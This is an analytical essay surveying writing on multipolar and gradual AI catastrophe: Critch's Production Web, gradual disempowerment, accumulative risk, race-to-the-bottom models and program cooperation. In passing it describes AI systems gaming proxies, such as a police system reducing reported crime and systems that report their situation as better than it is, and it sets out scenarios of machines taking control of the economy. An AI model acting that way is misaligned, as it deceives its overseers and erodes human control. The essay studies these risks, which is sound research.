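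Christiano didn't present this as the most likely future. It assumes alignment is harder and society more competent than he expected. Shah thought both stories required failures of both alignment and coordination, and that fixing either failure would make the stories implausible. Critch agreed. Shah still preferred that technical researchers work on alignment, other things being equal, while Critch wanted more newcomers to work on cooperation. This disagreement was much smaller than the one about whether alignment was useful at all.

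### Two firms and two honest advisers

Part of the problem remains even when AI systems are loyal to their owners, as a prisoner's dilemma shows. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but both do better if neither acts selfishly than if both do. Suppose two shipping companies use AI to run their fleets, and each board reviews the AI's major decisions. Reviews cause delays, but dropping them leads to accidents that cost both companies money. The table gives invented yearly profits in millions of pounds, with company A's first.

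| | B keeps its reviews | B drops its reviews |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its reviews | 10, 10 | 4, 14 |
| A drops its reviews | 14, 4 | 6, 6 |

Dropping its reviews raises A's profit from 10 to 14 if B keeps its own, and from 4 to 6 if B drops them too. B faces the same choice, so an honest adviser tells each board to drop the reviews, and each company earns 6 when both could have earned 10. The advisers can explain this problem to the boards, but the explanation doesn't help as long as each company has to decide alone.

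Suppose the advisers can draft a contract that a court will enforce, with a fine of 5 for dropping the reviews. A company that breaks the contract earns 14 − 5 = 9 instead of 10 if the other keeps its reviews, and 6 − 5 = 1 instead of 4 if the other drops them. Both companies therefore keep their reviews, and both are glad to sign because each earns 10 instead of 6. If inspectors miss some violations, the average fine per violation must still exceed 4, which is what a company gains by cheating an honest partner. Inspectors must catch more than 80% of violations if the fine is 5, but just over 20% is enough if the fine is 20.

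This case supports Christiano's reply, since capable advisers could find such agreements and help monitor them. But the contract may collapse if a third company in a country with laxer rules refuses to sign. Governments would have to enforce a similar agreement themselves.

Agreements can also leave out the people who suffer. Suppose the companies earn 12 each when both drop their reviews, because people living near the ports now bear £30 million of the damage. The companies prefer this to earning 10 each, and loyal advisers would help them get it. In the Production Web, the owners have a strong reason to sign a better agreement because they die with everyone else, but they wouldn't have such a reason in many smaller disasters.

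### When institutions stop needing people

The situation of the people near the ports is closer to the concern that Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, including Krueger, raise in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people. People steer these systems openly by voting and choosing what to buy, but they also have influence because nothing works without their labour. If AI takes over the labour, both kinds of influence weaken, even without a plot by the machines or a sudden jump in their abilities.

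In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy, and workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century. Companies make things people want because people have money, and most people have money because they work. If AI does the work, that income no longer goes to workers. In a milder outcome, which Christiano describes in his answer to Hanson's objection, people stay rich but lose influence. In a worse one, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until they can't afford necessities.

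Culture has a similar safeguard. Harmful ideas have always needed people to hold and spread them, so an idea that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems can invent ideas and spread them to other AI systems, which removes this limit. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, an erratic personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023 and did little actual harm. News stories and posts about Sydney became part of the training data for later models, and a few lines of text can now make models from other companies imitate it.

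States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse orders. Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens, so they can have less reason to listen to them. An automated economy could put many more governments in that position, and automated police and armies would make protest less effective.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on a healthy state to protect people from a bad economy can move the problem elsewhere. If the state taxes AI companies and gives everyone an income, citizens depend on the state for their living, but the state no longer depends on them for revenue. The companies can also use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion.

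This argument is stronger than the Production Web in one respect. A loyal adviser can tell an unemployed worker exactly how much influence they are losing, but it can't make an employer or a government need them again. The worker is in the same position as the people near the ports, who were never included in the negotiations.

Kulveit and colleagues don't completely answer Christiano, though. They say that society can drift away from human interests even while each AI follows "the local specification of its goals". But an AI can follow its specification without being loyal to its owner, as the imaginary police system did when it reduced reported crime. If every AI remained loyal, the owners would still be in charge. Most people might have lost their power to a few others, which would be terrible, but humanity as a whole would not have lost control. To argue that humanity could lose control,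 Kulveit and colleagues rely on AI work becoming too fast and complex to oversee, and on competition removing decision-makers who insist on overseeing it.

They suggest AI delegates to represent people's interests, better forecasting and new bargaining tools, all much like Christiano's advisers. They also suggest measuring the share of the economy that AI controls, taxing AI revenues and requiring human oversight of important decisions. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because countries that give up its benefits may fall behind those that don't. They say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

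### Slow harm and sudden collapse

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, instead distinguishes decisive from accumulative risks. A decisive risk is the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. An accumulative risk builds up through smaller disruptions that make society less resilient, until some event triggers a collapse from which it can't recover. Kasirzadeh compares this buildup to greenhouse gas emissions, which seem trivial individually but may not be in total.

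Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible. Criminals have hacked household devices and use them to attack power grids. Governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem makes the others harder to handle, so a disturbance that a healthier society would have survived can spread from one weakened system to the next.

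Whether the AI systems are loyal is a separate matter. A network of hacked refrigerators may serve its criminal owner perfectly, so much of the 2040 scenario is ordinary misuse with unusually bad consequences. Accumulative risk also differs somewhat from gradual disempowerment, which doesn't need a final trigger. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) groups the two under "gradual loss of control", with a diagram in which people lose their jobs and then can't afford to live. This grouping hides a practical difference, because stronger power grids and better emergency planning might prevent the collapse Kasirzadeh describes while doing almost nothing for people the economy no longer needs.

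The distinction is more useful for deciding what counts as work on existential risk. If small harms can add up to a catastrophe, research on surveillance or misinformation may reduce that risk even if the researchers have never thought about superintelligence. Kasirzadeh complained that philosophers had not properly represented or defended the idea that harms can add up this way, but didn't claim that everyone had ignored it.

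### Where is the resistance?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises the accounts of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues for leaving out much of what people do when technology threatens them. Jedlička thinks the feedback in both accounts only makes things worse, and that both imagine a society sliding towards disaster without serious opposition. In Jedlička's view, real societies interpret what is happening, form movements and fight back, and people decide whether to take up the possibilities that technology may create.

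Beliefs about AI can also change the outcome. If enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Similarly, a widespread expectation that AI will take over could produce political conflict well before any AI is able to take over. Jedlička calls such a break in social life a social singularity, and argues that it could interrupt or reverse a trend that looks smooth in theory.

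This is a serious objection to any forecast that simply extends present trends, but it is less fair as a description of the two papers. Kulveit and colleagues ask directly whether people would notice and coordinate, and give reasons they might fail. Kasirzadeh describes citizens resisting surveillance, although the government responds by increasing it, and includes temporary recoveries in a diagram of the accumulative path. Neither Kulveit and colleagues nor Kasirzadeh says when resistance would succeed. Critch's stories have a similar weakness, since the people in them object too late or accept a free house.

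Resistance wouldn't necessarily make the future safe, either. Jedlička expects conflict, which gives governments another reason to automate their armies. If Jedlička is right, the slow and orderly decline these papers describe is unlikely, but the alternative could be better or worse.

### Facts and definitions

Some of these disagreements are about the word "aligned". Critch says that an automated chief executive is highly aligned if it obeys the board's order to stop consulting them. Christiano says that it is misaligned if it then takes the company somewhere the board would hate. They could agree on everything the machine does and still describe it differently. Kulveit and colleagues call a whole economy or state aligned to the degree that it satisfies what people want. In that sense, an economy can become misaligned while every AI in it obeys its owner, but this leaves open whether better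 AI alignment would have prevented it.

There is a factual disagreement about whether companies that keep people in charge would fall behind quickly or could stay competitive for a very long time. The answer depends on how much human review slows a company down, which researchers could measure in firms that already use AI. Other factual questions are whether loyal advisers would see a disaster coming, whether rivals could verify an agreement in time, and whether governments would still listen to people whose labour they no longer needed.

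AI systems that each serve their owners can still lead those owners into an outcome they all regret, as in the example of the two shipping companies, and can help them harm everyone else. It is much less certain that such systems could cause human extinction, because the owners would have every reason to prevent it and very capable AI to help them. Critch was right that bargaining is a separate problem from alignment, but the Production Web doesn't show that the bargaining problem would still be deadly once alignment was solved.

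## Which of these ideas had earlier writers already set out?

Bostrom had distinguished alignment from bargaining by 2014. Late in *Superintelligence*, he says he thinks cooperation would still be useful once people had learned to control their AI, because it would reduce the danger of mass poverty, of evolution wearing away human values, and of wars and technology races. He spends only a few sentences on this, seven years before Critch made it the subject of a long post.

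The critics of 2019 to 2021 made five main claims. The table shows how fully earlier writers had stated each one. "Fully stated" means that someone had already published both the claim and a good reason for it. "Partly stated" means that an important piece of the argument was missing.

| Claim | Who made it from 2019 to 2021 | In print before 2019? |
|---|---|---|
| Competition erodes safety | Zwetsloot and Dafoe; Critch and Krueger | Fully stated, with a mathematical model |
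| People can lose control without a takeover | Christiano; Critch | Fully stated, for a world of digital minds |
| Selection or crude proxies crowd out human values | Christiano; Dafoe | Selection fully stated, proxies partly |
| AI systems that serve their owners can do joint harm | Critch | Partly stated |
| One AI may have several principals | Critch and Krueger | Partly stated, with the mathematics for differing beliefs absent until 2017 |

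### Races to build the first AI

Bostrom wrote in his book that a race dynamic exists whenever one project fears that another will overtake it, even if the rival isn't close. For example, the Allies hurried to build the atomic bomb because they wrongly believed that Germany might be about to succeed.

Bostrom imagines several teams racing to build superintelligence. If they are equally capable, the team that takes the fewest precautions wins, so each has a reason to take slightly fewer than its rivals until nobody takes any. A country falling behind might attack the leader, and the leader might attack first to prevent this. But Bostrom expects most of the harm to come from missing precautions, not from fighting.

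Shulman and Armstrong (2011) wrote about AI arms races. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) used a mathematical model to calculate how much safety teams would give up when racing to build the first AI. In the model, each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, c − s, wins the race. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

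A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins. If e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows that the leading team is ahead of the next one by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can stay behind, which is worth

s × (1 − e)

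because the leader's AI works with probability s and is then worth 1 − e to a rival. To overtake, the second team must cut its own safety to just below s − d. Its AI then works with roughly that probability, so overtaking is worth almost

s − d

The second team stays behind if s × (1 − e) is at least s − d, which simplifies to s ≤ d/e. The leader wants its AI to work, so it takes as many precautions as it can without giving the second team a reason to overtake:

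s = d/e, or 1 if d is larger than e

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. If the teams disliked each other half as much, safety would rise to 0.8 and the chance of disaster would fall to 20%. A lead of 0.5 or more would let the leader take every precaution even with enmity at 0.5.

If the leader is more careful and chooses 0.5 instead of 0.4, the second team would get 0.25 by staying behind but almost 0.3 by overtaking. If it overtakes and the leader doesn't respond, the chance of disaster rises to just over 70%. So the model already contained a case that meets Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test for structural risk, which is that one party's restraint fails to reduce the danger. Anthropic used much the same reasoning in 2026 when it dropped its promise to pause.

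The formula gives the safest of several stable outcomes. Only the winner's precautions matter, so a team that expects to lose loses nothing by abandoning its own. If the second team did this, the leader would have to cut its safety to 0.2 to stay ahead, and neither team could then do better by changing only its own safety level. Safety stops falling at 0.4 if both teams start with full precautions and cut them step by step in response to each other. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams might reach an equilibrium this way.

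Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average danger before anyone knows how big the lead will be. If each team's capability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and enmity is 0.5, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% |
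| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams make the race more dangerous in all three cases, and the race is safest when teams know no one's capability, not even their own. In the table, though, teams that know everyone's capability are safer than teams that know only their own, and the 2013 paper mentions this exception for cases where enmity is low and capability matters relatively little. Bostrom therefore overstates the result in *Superintelligence* when he writes that the models are "unequivocal" that information is bad and that each increase in information makes the race worse.

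The model makes the strong assumption that the first AI will be so powerful that the losing teams get only what the winner allows. It also assumes that cutting precautions always saves time, that all teams are equally hostile to each other, and that no team hates a rival enough to prefer a disaster to that rival's victory. The teams can't sign the kind of contract that rescued the two shipping companies, although Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust and merging projects.

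The claim that competition erodes safety had therefore been fully stated by 2013. Zwetsloot and Dafoe extended it to ordinary products, such as Uber's cars, for which competition has no end point.

### Losing the economy without a fight

Chapter 11 of *Superintelligence* is about a future with many competing superintelligent powers. Bostrom starts with an economy that has secure property, little regulation and cheap digital workers. Many of these workers are emulations, computer copies of particular human brains. An employer who needs another accountant can copy one almost instantly, so wages fall towards the cost of running a copy. That cost may be less than a person needs for food.

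Bostrom compares human workers to horses. Carriages and ploughs made horses more productive, but cars and tractors later replaced them, and the number of horses in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to 2 million in the early 1950s. The economist Tyler Cowen expects machines to keep complementing human work, and thinks that people who get rich by working with machines will hire others as personal servants, coaches and companions. *Superintelligence 17*, a 2015 post for a reading group on Bostrom's book, quotes Cowen but says it is hard to see how a person could earn more than a machine costs to run once the machine can do everything the person can.

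Unlike horses, people own things and can vote. Bostrom estimates that about 30% of world income goes to owners of capital and the rest to workers. If machines did all the work, nearly all income would go to the owners, but the economy might grow so much that even a small pension became a fortune. Governments could tax this wealth, and a single country might be able to support everyone on Earth with no more than the share of income that many countries now spend on foreign aid.

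People could still lose most of the economy even if nobody attacked them or broke a law. Bostrom points out that skilled investors usually earn more than unskilled ones, and that machines would be more skilled than people. Suppose people own 90% of all wealth and earn 10% a year on it, while machines own the rest and earn 20%. If everyone reinvests, people will be more than 100 times richer after 50 years but will own only about 10% of the total. Christiano said something very similar to Carlier and Davidson in 2020, when he compared the rise of AI to the rise of China.

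Bostrom doubts that property rights would hold up as well as they do in this example. If machines can gradually transfer wealth to themselves, people may lose their wealth before they can react. Population growth is another danger. Software can copy itself in minutes, so if every new digital mind received a share of the common wealth, the average share would soon fall to whatever a mind needs to survive. Biological people would mostly live on tiny savings. Bostrom suggests they might take drugs to stunt their growth, because a smaller body is cheaper to feed.

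In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) distinguishes sudden catastrophes from "a different set of existential risks" in which the world ends gradually. A draft had circulated in May 2001, and Hanson and Wei Dai commented on the paper. Bostrom says that one kind of agent can outcompete another by taking its resources until it dies out, or by growing so much faster that the other ends up with almost none of the world, even if the other's numbers never fall. He adds that the faster-growing group might rob the slower one openly or persuade governments to pass unfair laws.

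So earlier writers had also fully stated the claim that people can lose control without a takeover, and they gave economic reasons for it. But the people in Bostrom's chapter know that they are poor, or that machines own nearly everything. In Christiano's first story, people may never find out what is happening to them, because the systems that report on their situation are trying to make it look good.

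### What competition selects for

Bostrom's 2004 paper is mainly about what kinds of minds would outcompete others. In the scenario he calls "The Mindless Outsourcers", people have copied their minds onto computers and can buy parts of other minds. One person stops doing arithmetic because a specialised module does it more cheaply. Then she hires a module to find the right words, and eventually one to run her life. People who prefer to think for themselves may enjoy it, as gardeners enjoy growing their own vegetables, but they are less efficient and lose out over time.

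The economy that remains could be richer and more intelligent than ours without containing anyone who is conscious. Bostrom retells this story in *Superintelligence* and calls the result a "Disneyland without children". He thinks this outcome is possible but not inevitable. For example, a mathematics module may work properly only inside a mind much like a human one, in which case there would be little to outsource.

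In his other scenario, minds stay conscious but do nothing except work. In the book's example, a company trains an excellent worker, sends the worker on holiday, and saves a copy of the mind on the morning it returns, rested and eager. Each morning the company starts a new copy from the saved version, has it work until evening, and deletes it. The copies might be blissfully happy or miserable. Bostrom thinks this would depend on which mood produced the most work, and he doesn't claim to know which mood that would be.

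Bostrom argues that competition may not go on producing music, jokes and dancing, even though it produced them in the past, because many of these habits probably evolved as signals. A peacock with an enormous tail must be healthy, because a sick one couldn't sustain it. Advanced minds could instead hire an auditor to confirm that they were healthy or rich, much as banks already look at statements rather than expensive watches. In the comments on *Superintelligence 17*, one reader asked why men trying to attract women don't already show them an app from an accounting firm. Another answered that the first man to do so would look weird, which suggests that signals can persist after they stop being useful, though perhaps not for millions of years.

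Bostrom's remedies in 2004 resemble later ones. He considered banning outsourcing but preferred to tax it and subsidize minds that still enjoy life. In 2025, Kulveit and colleagues suggested taxing AI revenues. Bostrom also explained why the market wouldn't solve the problem by itself. A million people may all want such minds to exist in the distant future, but each can see that one contribution makes almost no difference, so nobody contributes.

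The psychiatrist Scott Alexander brought this kind of argument to many more readers in "Meditations on Moloch", a July 2014 post on his blog Slate Star Codex. He drew on *Superintelligence*, which had just come out, but most of his examples don't involve AI. In one, a thousand fish farms share a lake. Each could earn $1,000 a month, but each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so none of them earns anything. They all install filters, which cost each farm $300 a month, and each then earns $700. Then one owner switches off his filter. He earns $999, everyone else earns $699, and the others soon start switching theirs off too.

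Alexander argues that in a close enough competition, anyone who sacrifices something valuable for an advantage will beat those who don't. Once everybody has made the sacrifice, nobody is ahead, and the valuable thing is gone. Dafoe later called this value erosion. The claim about selection had been fully stated at least ten years before Christiano's post, with the reasons, an objection and possible remedies.

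Earlier writers had given proxies less attention of this kind. Bostrom discussed at length how a superintelligence might satisfy the wording of its goal and ignore the meaning, and Amodei and colleagues treated reward hacking as a practical problem in 2016, but both considered a single machine with a badly chosen goal. Christiano described a whole society that improves every figure it can measure while losing its ability to check the rest, and none of these earlier works describes that combination.

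### Hanson's crowded future

Hanson had been writing about a world of many digital minds since 1994, when he published an essay on emulations in the magazine *Extropy*. In 2004 Bostrom cited the essay on the economics of emulations, along with a 1998 paper by Hanson on how competition would shape the settlement of space.

In late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued at length on the blog Overcoming Bias about whether one self-improving AI could take over. Hanson said that intelligence is only a name for being good at many different tasks, so there is no single part of a mind to improve. He also argued that a project that traded tools and ideas with others would usually do better than one that tried to make everything itself, so the gains would spread.

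The difference affected what each of them wanted people to work on. An AI's values matter most if it alone decides the future, but if there are many AIs, the rules they live under matter too. In a 2009 post called "Prefer Law To Values", Hanson argued that people should care less about whether future robots share their values than about whether humans and robots obey the same laws. He reasoned that machines would need property rights to deal with one another, and that robbing humans might weaken those rights for everybody.

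Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a society of emulations in great detail. The emulations are mostly copies of a small number of very productive people, live in a few dense cities, and work for wages close to what it costs to run them. The economy doubles about every month. Ordinary humans no longer have jobs, but those who invested early live comfortably on their savings. The era may last only a year or two of ordinary time before something else replaces it.

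Hanson clearly recognized that there might be more than one powerful AI. His work is weaker evidence that others had already described the danger, because he mostly didn't consider such a world dangerous. He expected emulations to find their lives worth living, and he had more faith than Bostrom that institutions would protect humans. Critch's Production Web starts from a similar picture of machines trading with machines, but it ends in human extinction.

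### Loyal systems and joint harm

The best early example of joint harm is the flash crash of 2010, which Critch and Krueger also cited. A large investor used a program to sell a huge number of stock-market contracts. The program sold faster when trading volume rose, because high volume normally means there are plenty of willing buyers. This time, many of the buyers were high-speed trading programs that resold the contracts to one another within moments. Their trades raised the volume, so the first program sold faster still, and prices collapsed.

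Bostrom describes the 2010 Flash Crash in a box near the beginning of *Superintelligence*. At the worst point, the market had lost a trillion dollars in value, and some shares sold for a cent while others sold for $100,000. An automatic safeguard then stopped trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover. Bostrom concludes that simple programs can have unexpected effects when they interact, and that a sensible assumption, such as treating volume as a measure of willing buyers, can become disastrous in unusual conditions.

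So Bostrom's book contains a case with both a bad proxy and several programs following their owners' instructions. But he calls it a "digression" and says the threat is "fundamentally different" from the ones he discusses later. This is the passage where he most clearly recognises, then sets aside, the kind of problem that Critch would later emphasise.

Alexander came closer to the Production Web. In his *Book Review* (2016) of *The Age of Em*, he imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. It replaces its inventor with an algorithm, its workers with robots and its chief executive with business software. Then an investment program replaces the shareholders, and other automated companies replace the drivers who used to buy the cars. Each step makes the company more efficient, but by the end it is making batteries that no person wants.

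In *Ascended Economy?*, a follow-up published on Slate Star Codex shortly afterwards, Alexander reduces the idea to two firms. One buys steel to make mining robots, and the other buys the robots to produce steel. Each needs only the other's product, so they could keep trading and growing without any human customers. Critch's factories do the same on a larger scale.

Alexander's essays don't explain how companies could reach this point while their AI systems were still loyal to human owners, which is the part of Critch's argument that his critics attacked most. In the essay, robots own the robot companies, so there is no human owner left to serve.

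In chapter 11 of Bostrom's book, people's share of the economy shrinks because machines are better investors. But Bostrom writes that if the control problem were completely solved, a person could have a machine manage her savings at no cost and earn as much as any machine does. Her share would no longer have to shrink. This supports Critch's opponents. Christiano made a similar point when he asked why aligned AI systems would let their shareholders lose everything.

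Bostrom was less confident about bargaining. Some machines might be able to make promises they can't break and prove to others that they have. Suppose a deal needs both sides' agreement, and one AI commits to refusing anything less than 99% of the gains. The other must accept 1% or get nothing. To protect itself, the second AI could commit in advance to refusing unfair offers. If each makes an uncompromising commitment before learning of the other's, there may be no deal, and Bostrom mentions total war as a possible result. The comment under Critch's post, about loyal AI systems that recommend automatic threats, describes a similar danger.

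Together, these passages contain most of Critch's claim. Alexander's fish farmers could each employ a perfectly loyal manager and still ruin the lake. But before 2019, none of these writers had argued in detail that ordinary companies with aligned AI might cause human extinction, so it seems fair to call the claim "partly stated".

### One AI for many people

Bostrom wrote a good deal about sharing a superintelligence. If rival projects join, they have less reason to hurry and can spend more on safety. Everyone on Earth shares the risk of such a project, so he thinks fairness requires that everyone also share the benefits. A small project can have many sponsors. In his most extreme example, all of humanity sponsors the project through the UN General Assembly, and a single scientist does the work.

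Bostrom also proposes what he calls a windfall clause. A company would promise that if its profits ever passed a very high threshold, such as a trillion dollars a year, it would divide the excess among all of humanity. The promise costs almost nothing today because hardly any company will ever have to keep it. Bostrom wants such agreements made early, while nobody knows who will win, because a project that is clearly ahead has much less reason to share.

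In chapter 11, the principals are rival states that already have superintelligent AI. They might jointly design a powerful agency to enforce their treaties, and each would want to inspect the design to check that the agency served its interests too. Bostrom acknowledges that they may fail to agree, just as two people can lose a deal worth a dollar because each insists on 60 cents.

The machine lacks a rule to follow when its principals disagree. Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 that an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer. He called this coherent extrapolated volition. It involves more than one person, but he didn't specify how to combine their extrapolated wishes. Harsanyi's 1955 theorem gives an answer if everyone has the same beliefs about the facts. Critch's own work in 2017 gave an answer for an AI whose principals have different beliefs, which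 Critch and Krueger could build on.

The classical literature therefore contained only part of this claim. Bostrom had explained why people should share an AI and why they might quarrel over it, and Critch and his colleagues asked what the AI should do during such a quarrel.

### Where the earlier writers differed

Even where earlier writers raised the same themes, they usually had a different kind of machine in mind. Hanson's workers and many of Bostrom's are emulations, which begin with a human personality and human wishes. Competition then changes them or favours the ones who care only about work. Christiano and Critch wrote about software that companies train or buy to do a job. It never had human values, and its owners may not know what it is trying to do.

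The earlier stories also tend to start later in AI's development. Bostrom's chapter 11 takes place after what he calls the transition, when machine intelligence already exists and runs most of the economy. The critics of 2019 to 2021 were mostly interested in how the world might get there. A government can respond to the Uber crash by changing the rules for testing cars next year, but it can't do much about a tax on outsourced thinking in a civilisation of digital minds. The race model does cover the period before the transition, but it ends when somebody builds the first AI.

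Bostrom also doubted that a world of many powers would last. Two projects might develop superintelligence a few days apart, with neither able to defeat the other. Research would then move thousands or even millions of times faster than before, so a few days might be enough for the leader to make another breakthrough and take control. The leader would lose this advantage if the projects could steal or copy each other's ideas just as quickly.

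Large organisations might grow until one dominates. They usually become inefficient because their members have interests of their own, but Shulman had argued that groups of emulations might be willing to die for the good of their fellow copies. A state could fill its army and police with copies of one loyal officer and replace each copy before its opinions could change. Bostrom thinks this would make it easier to concentrate power, whether the government used that power to protect democracy or to abolish it.

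The remaining route is a treaty. Rivals would need to check that nobody was cheating, perhaps by questioning officials with a reliable lie detector. Bostrom points out that a leader could evade this test by ordering a secret weapons programme, telling her staff to hide it from her, and then having her memory of the order erased. If the parties gave an agency enough power to prevent such evasion and enforce the treaty against any of them, they would have created a singleton by agreement.

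Bostrom had argued since at least 2004 that only a singleton could keep evolution from going wrong, because a country that protected music and leisure and gave up some output would fall behind one that didn't. Alexander reaches a similar conclusion in "Meditations on Moloch", where he hopes for a superintelligence that shares human values and is strong enough to end the competition.

If a singleton is the solution to competition, then worrying about competition is a reason to study how to give one AI the right values. Bostrom takes this step at the end of chapter 11 of *Superintelligence*. After 26 pages on multipolar futures, he decides that they wouldn't necessarily be attractive even if they were stable, and returns to the question of "how we could safely keep a single superintelligent AI". Critch and Krueger's multiplicity thesis instead led them to focus on the cases with many owners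 and many AI systems.

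## How much research and attention had these risks received by 2019?

Bostrom's 26 pages on multipolar futures could have started a research programme if enough people had built on them. We can check roughly how many did, because by 2018 AI safety had several hundred publications, about a dozen organisations with paid staff, and its own literature reviews.

### What the literature reviews covered

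*Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) surveyed proposals for dealing with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks. It sorted the proposals into action by society, external constraints on an AI, and designs that make an AI safe from within. Its first release already covered more than 250 references.

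Writers before 2015 evidently saw safety as a problem for society as well as for engineers, since one category of their proposals is societal. Those proposals ranged from ignoring the matter to banning AGI. But the categories describe remedies, so we can't use them to count how many of the writers thought competition or institutions were part of the cause. Someone might want a ban, for example, because one badly designed machine could kill everyone.

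A later review, *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018), is more useful because it sorts problems as well as remedies. In May 2018, nine months before Zwetsloot and Dafoe's article, it compared six published research agendas and grouped the problems into seven clusters. Six are about a single system: giving it the right goals, keeping it reliable, letting people correct it, protecting it from attackers, preventing disasters while it learns, and understanding its decisions. The seventh, "societal consequences", contains all the legal, economic, political and military problems. Only the agenda by Russell and colleagues was broad enough to cover this seventh cluster.

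Two years later, Critch and Krueger also singled out Russell and colleagues as the exception when they compared agendas. The two comparisons share some documents, so they are not independent samples. But Everitt and colleagues, who had no programme of multi-agent research to promote, read the agendas in much the same way.

They also listed five less obvious problems that had received less attention. One was multi-agent systems, which they covered in two sentences. Both were about copies of the same AI, not rival AIs with different owners. Copies can learn faster by working in parallel, but they make it harder to speak of one agent.

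"AGI Safety Literature Review", by Everitt and colleagues, covers structural risk mainly in its policy section. Of about 20 pages of main text, some seven describe ideas for designing safe AGI, and none of their headings concerns an AI with several owners or several AIs in competition. Another three pages or so cover public policy, and the race to develop AI is a main theme there. Everitt and colleagues warn about growing talk of an AI "arms race", cite the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, and describe China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Someone who reads only the technical pages could conclude that nobody was working on competition. Even with policy included, structural risk takes up less than 15% of the main text, because the policy pages also deal with standards committees, research grants and data protection law.

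### Counting papers

In December 2020, Riedel and Deibel published a much larger count, *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*. TAI stands for transformative AI, which roughly means AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. They tried to find everything that 17 organisations with an interest in safety had written in a traditional format between 2016 and 2020, and found about 360 items. They also collected about 570 other items less systematically, including older papers and blog posts. They classed each item as technical safety or "meta" safety, which covers governance, policy, forecasting and strategy for deploying AI.

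The totals depend heavily on what one counts. These are their figures for technical safety:

| What is counted | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers from the safety organisations | 73 | 50 |
| Papers from all organisations | 92 | 82 |
| The count with blog posts included | 125 | 161 |

Technical research fell by nearly a third in a year on the narrowest count, but grew by more than a quarter on the widest. Riedel and Deibel couldn't explain the fall. They thought the pandemic, missing papers or a move towards blogging might be responsible, and they warned readers not to draw strong conclusions from any of their data.

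Meta safety showed no such fall, and around half of the 17 organisations worked mainly on strategy, policy or philosophy. Including governance therefore changes the results considerably, as it did with the 2018 review, but it doesn't give a figure for structural risk. Meta safety includes both forecasts of when AGI will arrive and proposals for treaties, and technical safety includes a proof about an AI with two owners along with all the work on one robot and one human. Riedel and Deibel hoped to add finer categories later.

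A bigger problem is their rule for deciding what belongs to the field, which excludes a paper if its author would probably have written it without any concern about transformative AI. This makes sense for a database meant to help donors compare safety organisations, which would otherwise have to include much of computer science. But it also means that the count includes a philosopher's one speculative paper about an AI race and omits a political scientist's 30 years of research on arms races. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought that most of the relevant expertise belonged to people like the political scientist. The rule therefore makes structural risk look more neglected than it would in a count of useful research from every discipline, though it does measure what AI safety researchers themselves had done.

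The main count also leaves out blog posts. Of the four texts that contain most of the testimony, only Critch and Krueger's long report would qualify, although Christiano's post soon became one of the field's standard references. The count also omits unpublished research, and in late 2018 MIRI decided to keep most of its results private unless it had a specific reason to release them.

### Programs that read each other's code

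Some early safety research dealt with more than one machine. By 2019, people at or close to MIRI had spent years writing papers on how computer programs could cooperate if they could read each other's source code.

Suppose the two shipping companies in the earlier prisoner's dilemma each let a program decide whether to keep safety reviews, and each program can read the other's code before choosing. A simple program could keep the reviews only if the other program is an exact copy of itself. Two copies would then cooperate safely. But adding a blank line to either program would end the cooperation, even though the line doesn't change what the program does.

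In a 2014 paper, "Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma", six researchers including Christiano and Yudkowsky studied a sturdier rule. The program keeps its reviews if it finds a mathematical proof that the other program will keep its own, and otherwise drops them.

A result in logic called Löb's theorem lets two programs with this rule both keep their reviews, even though each is waiting for proof about the other. By this theorem, if a system of mathematics can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can also prove the statement. Take the statement "both programs keep their reviews". If it were provable, each program would find the proof and keep its reviews, which would make the statement true. Anyone, including the programs, can confirm this by reading the code. The statement is therefore provable, so each program finds the proof and both companies keep their reviews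 without a court or a fine.

The rule also protects the company using it. No proof exists that a program which always drops its reviews will keep them, so the company drops its own reviews when it meets such a program. Because the rule depends on what the other program does, a blank line no longer matters.

The 2014 result assumes that the programs can search for proofs without limit. In 2016 Critch showed that programs with a limited search can cooperate in a similar way if the limit is high enough. So two of the main witnesses, Christiano and Critch, had worked on cooperation between machines several years before the complaints.

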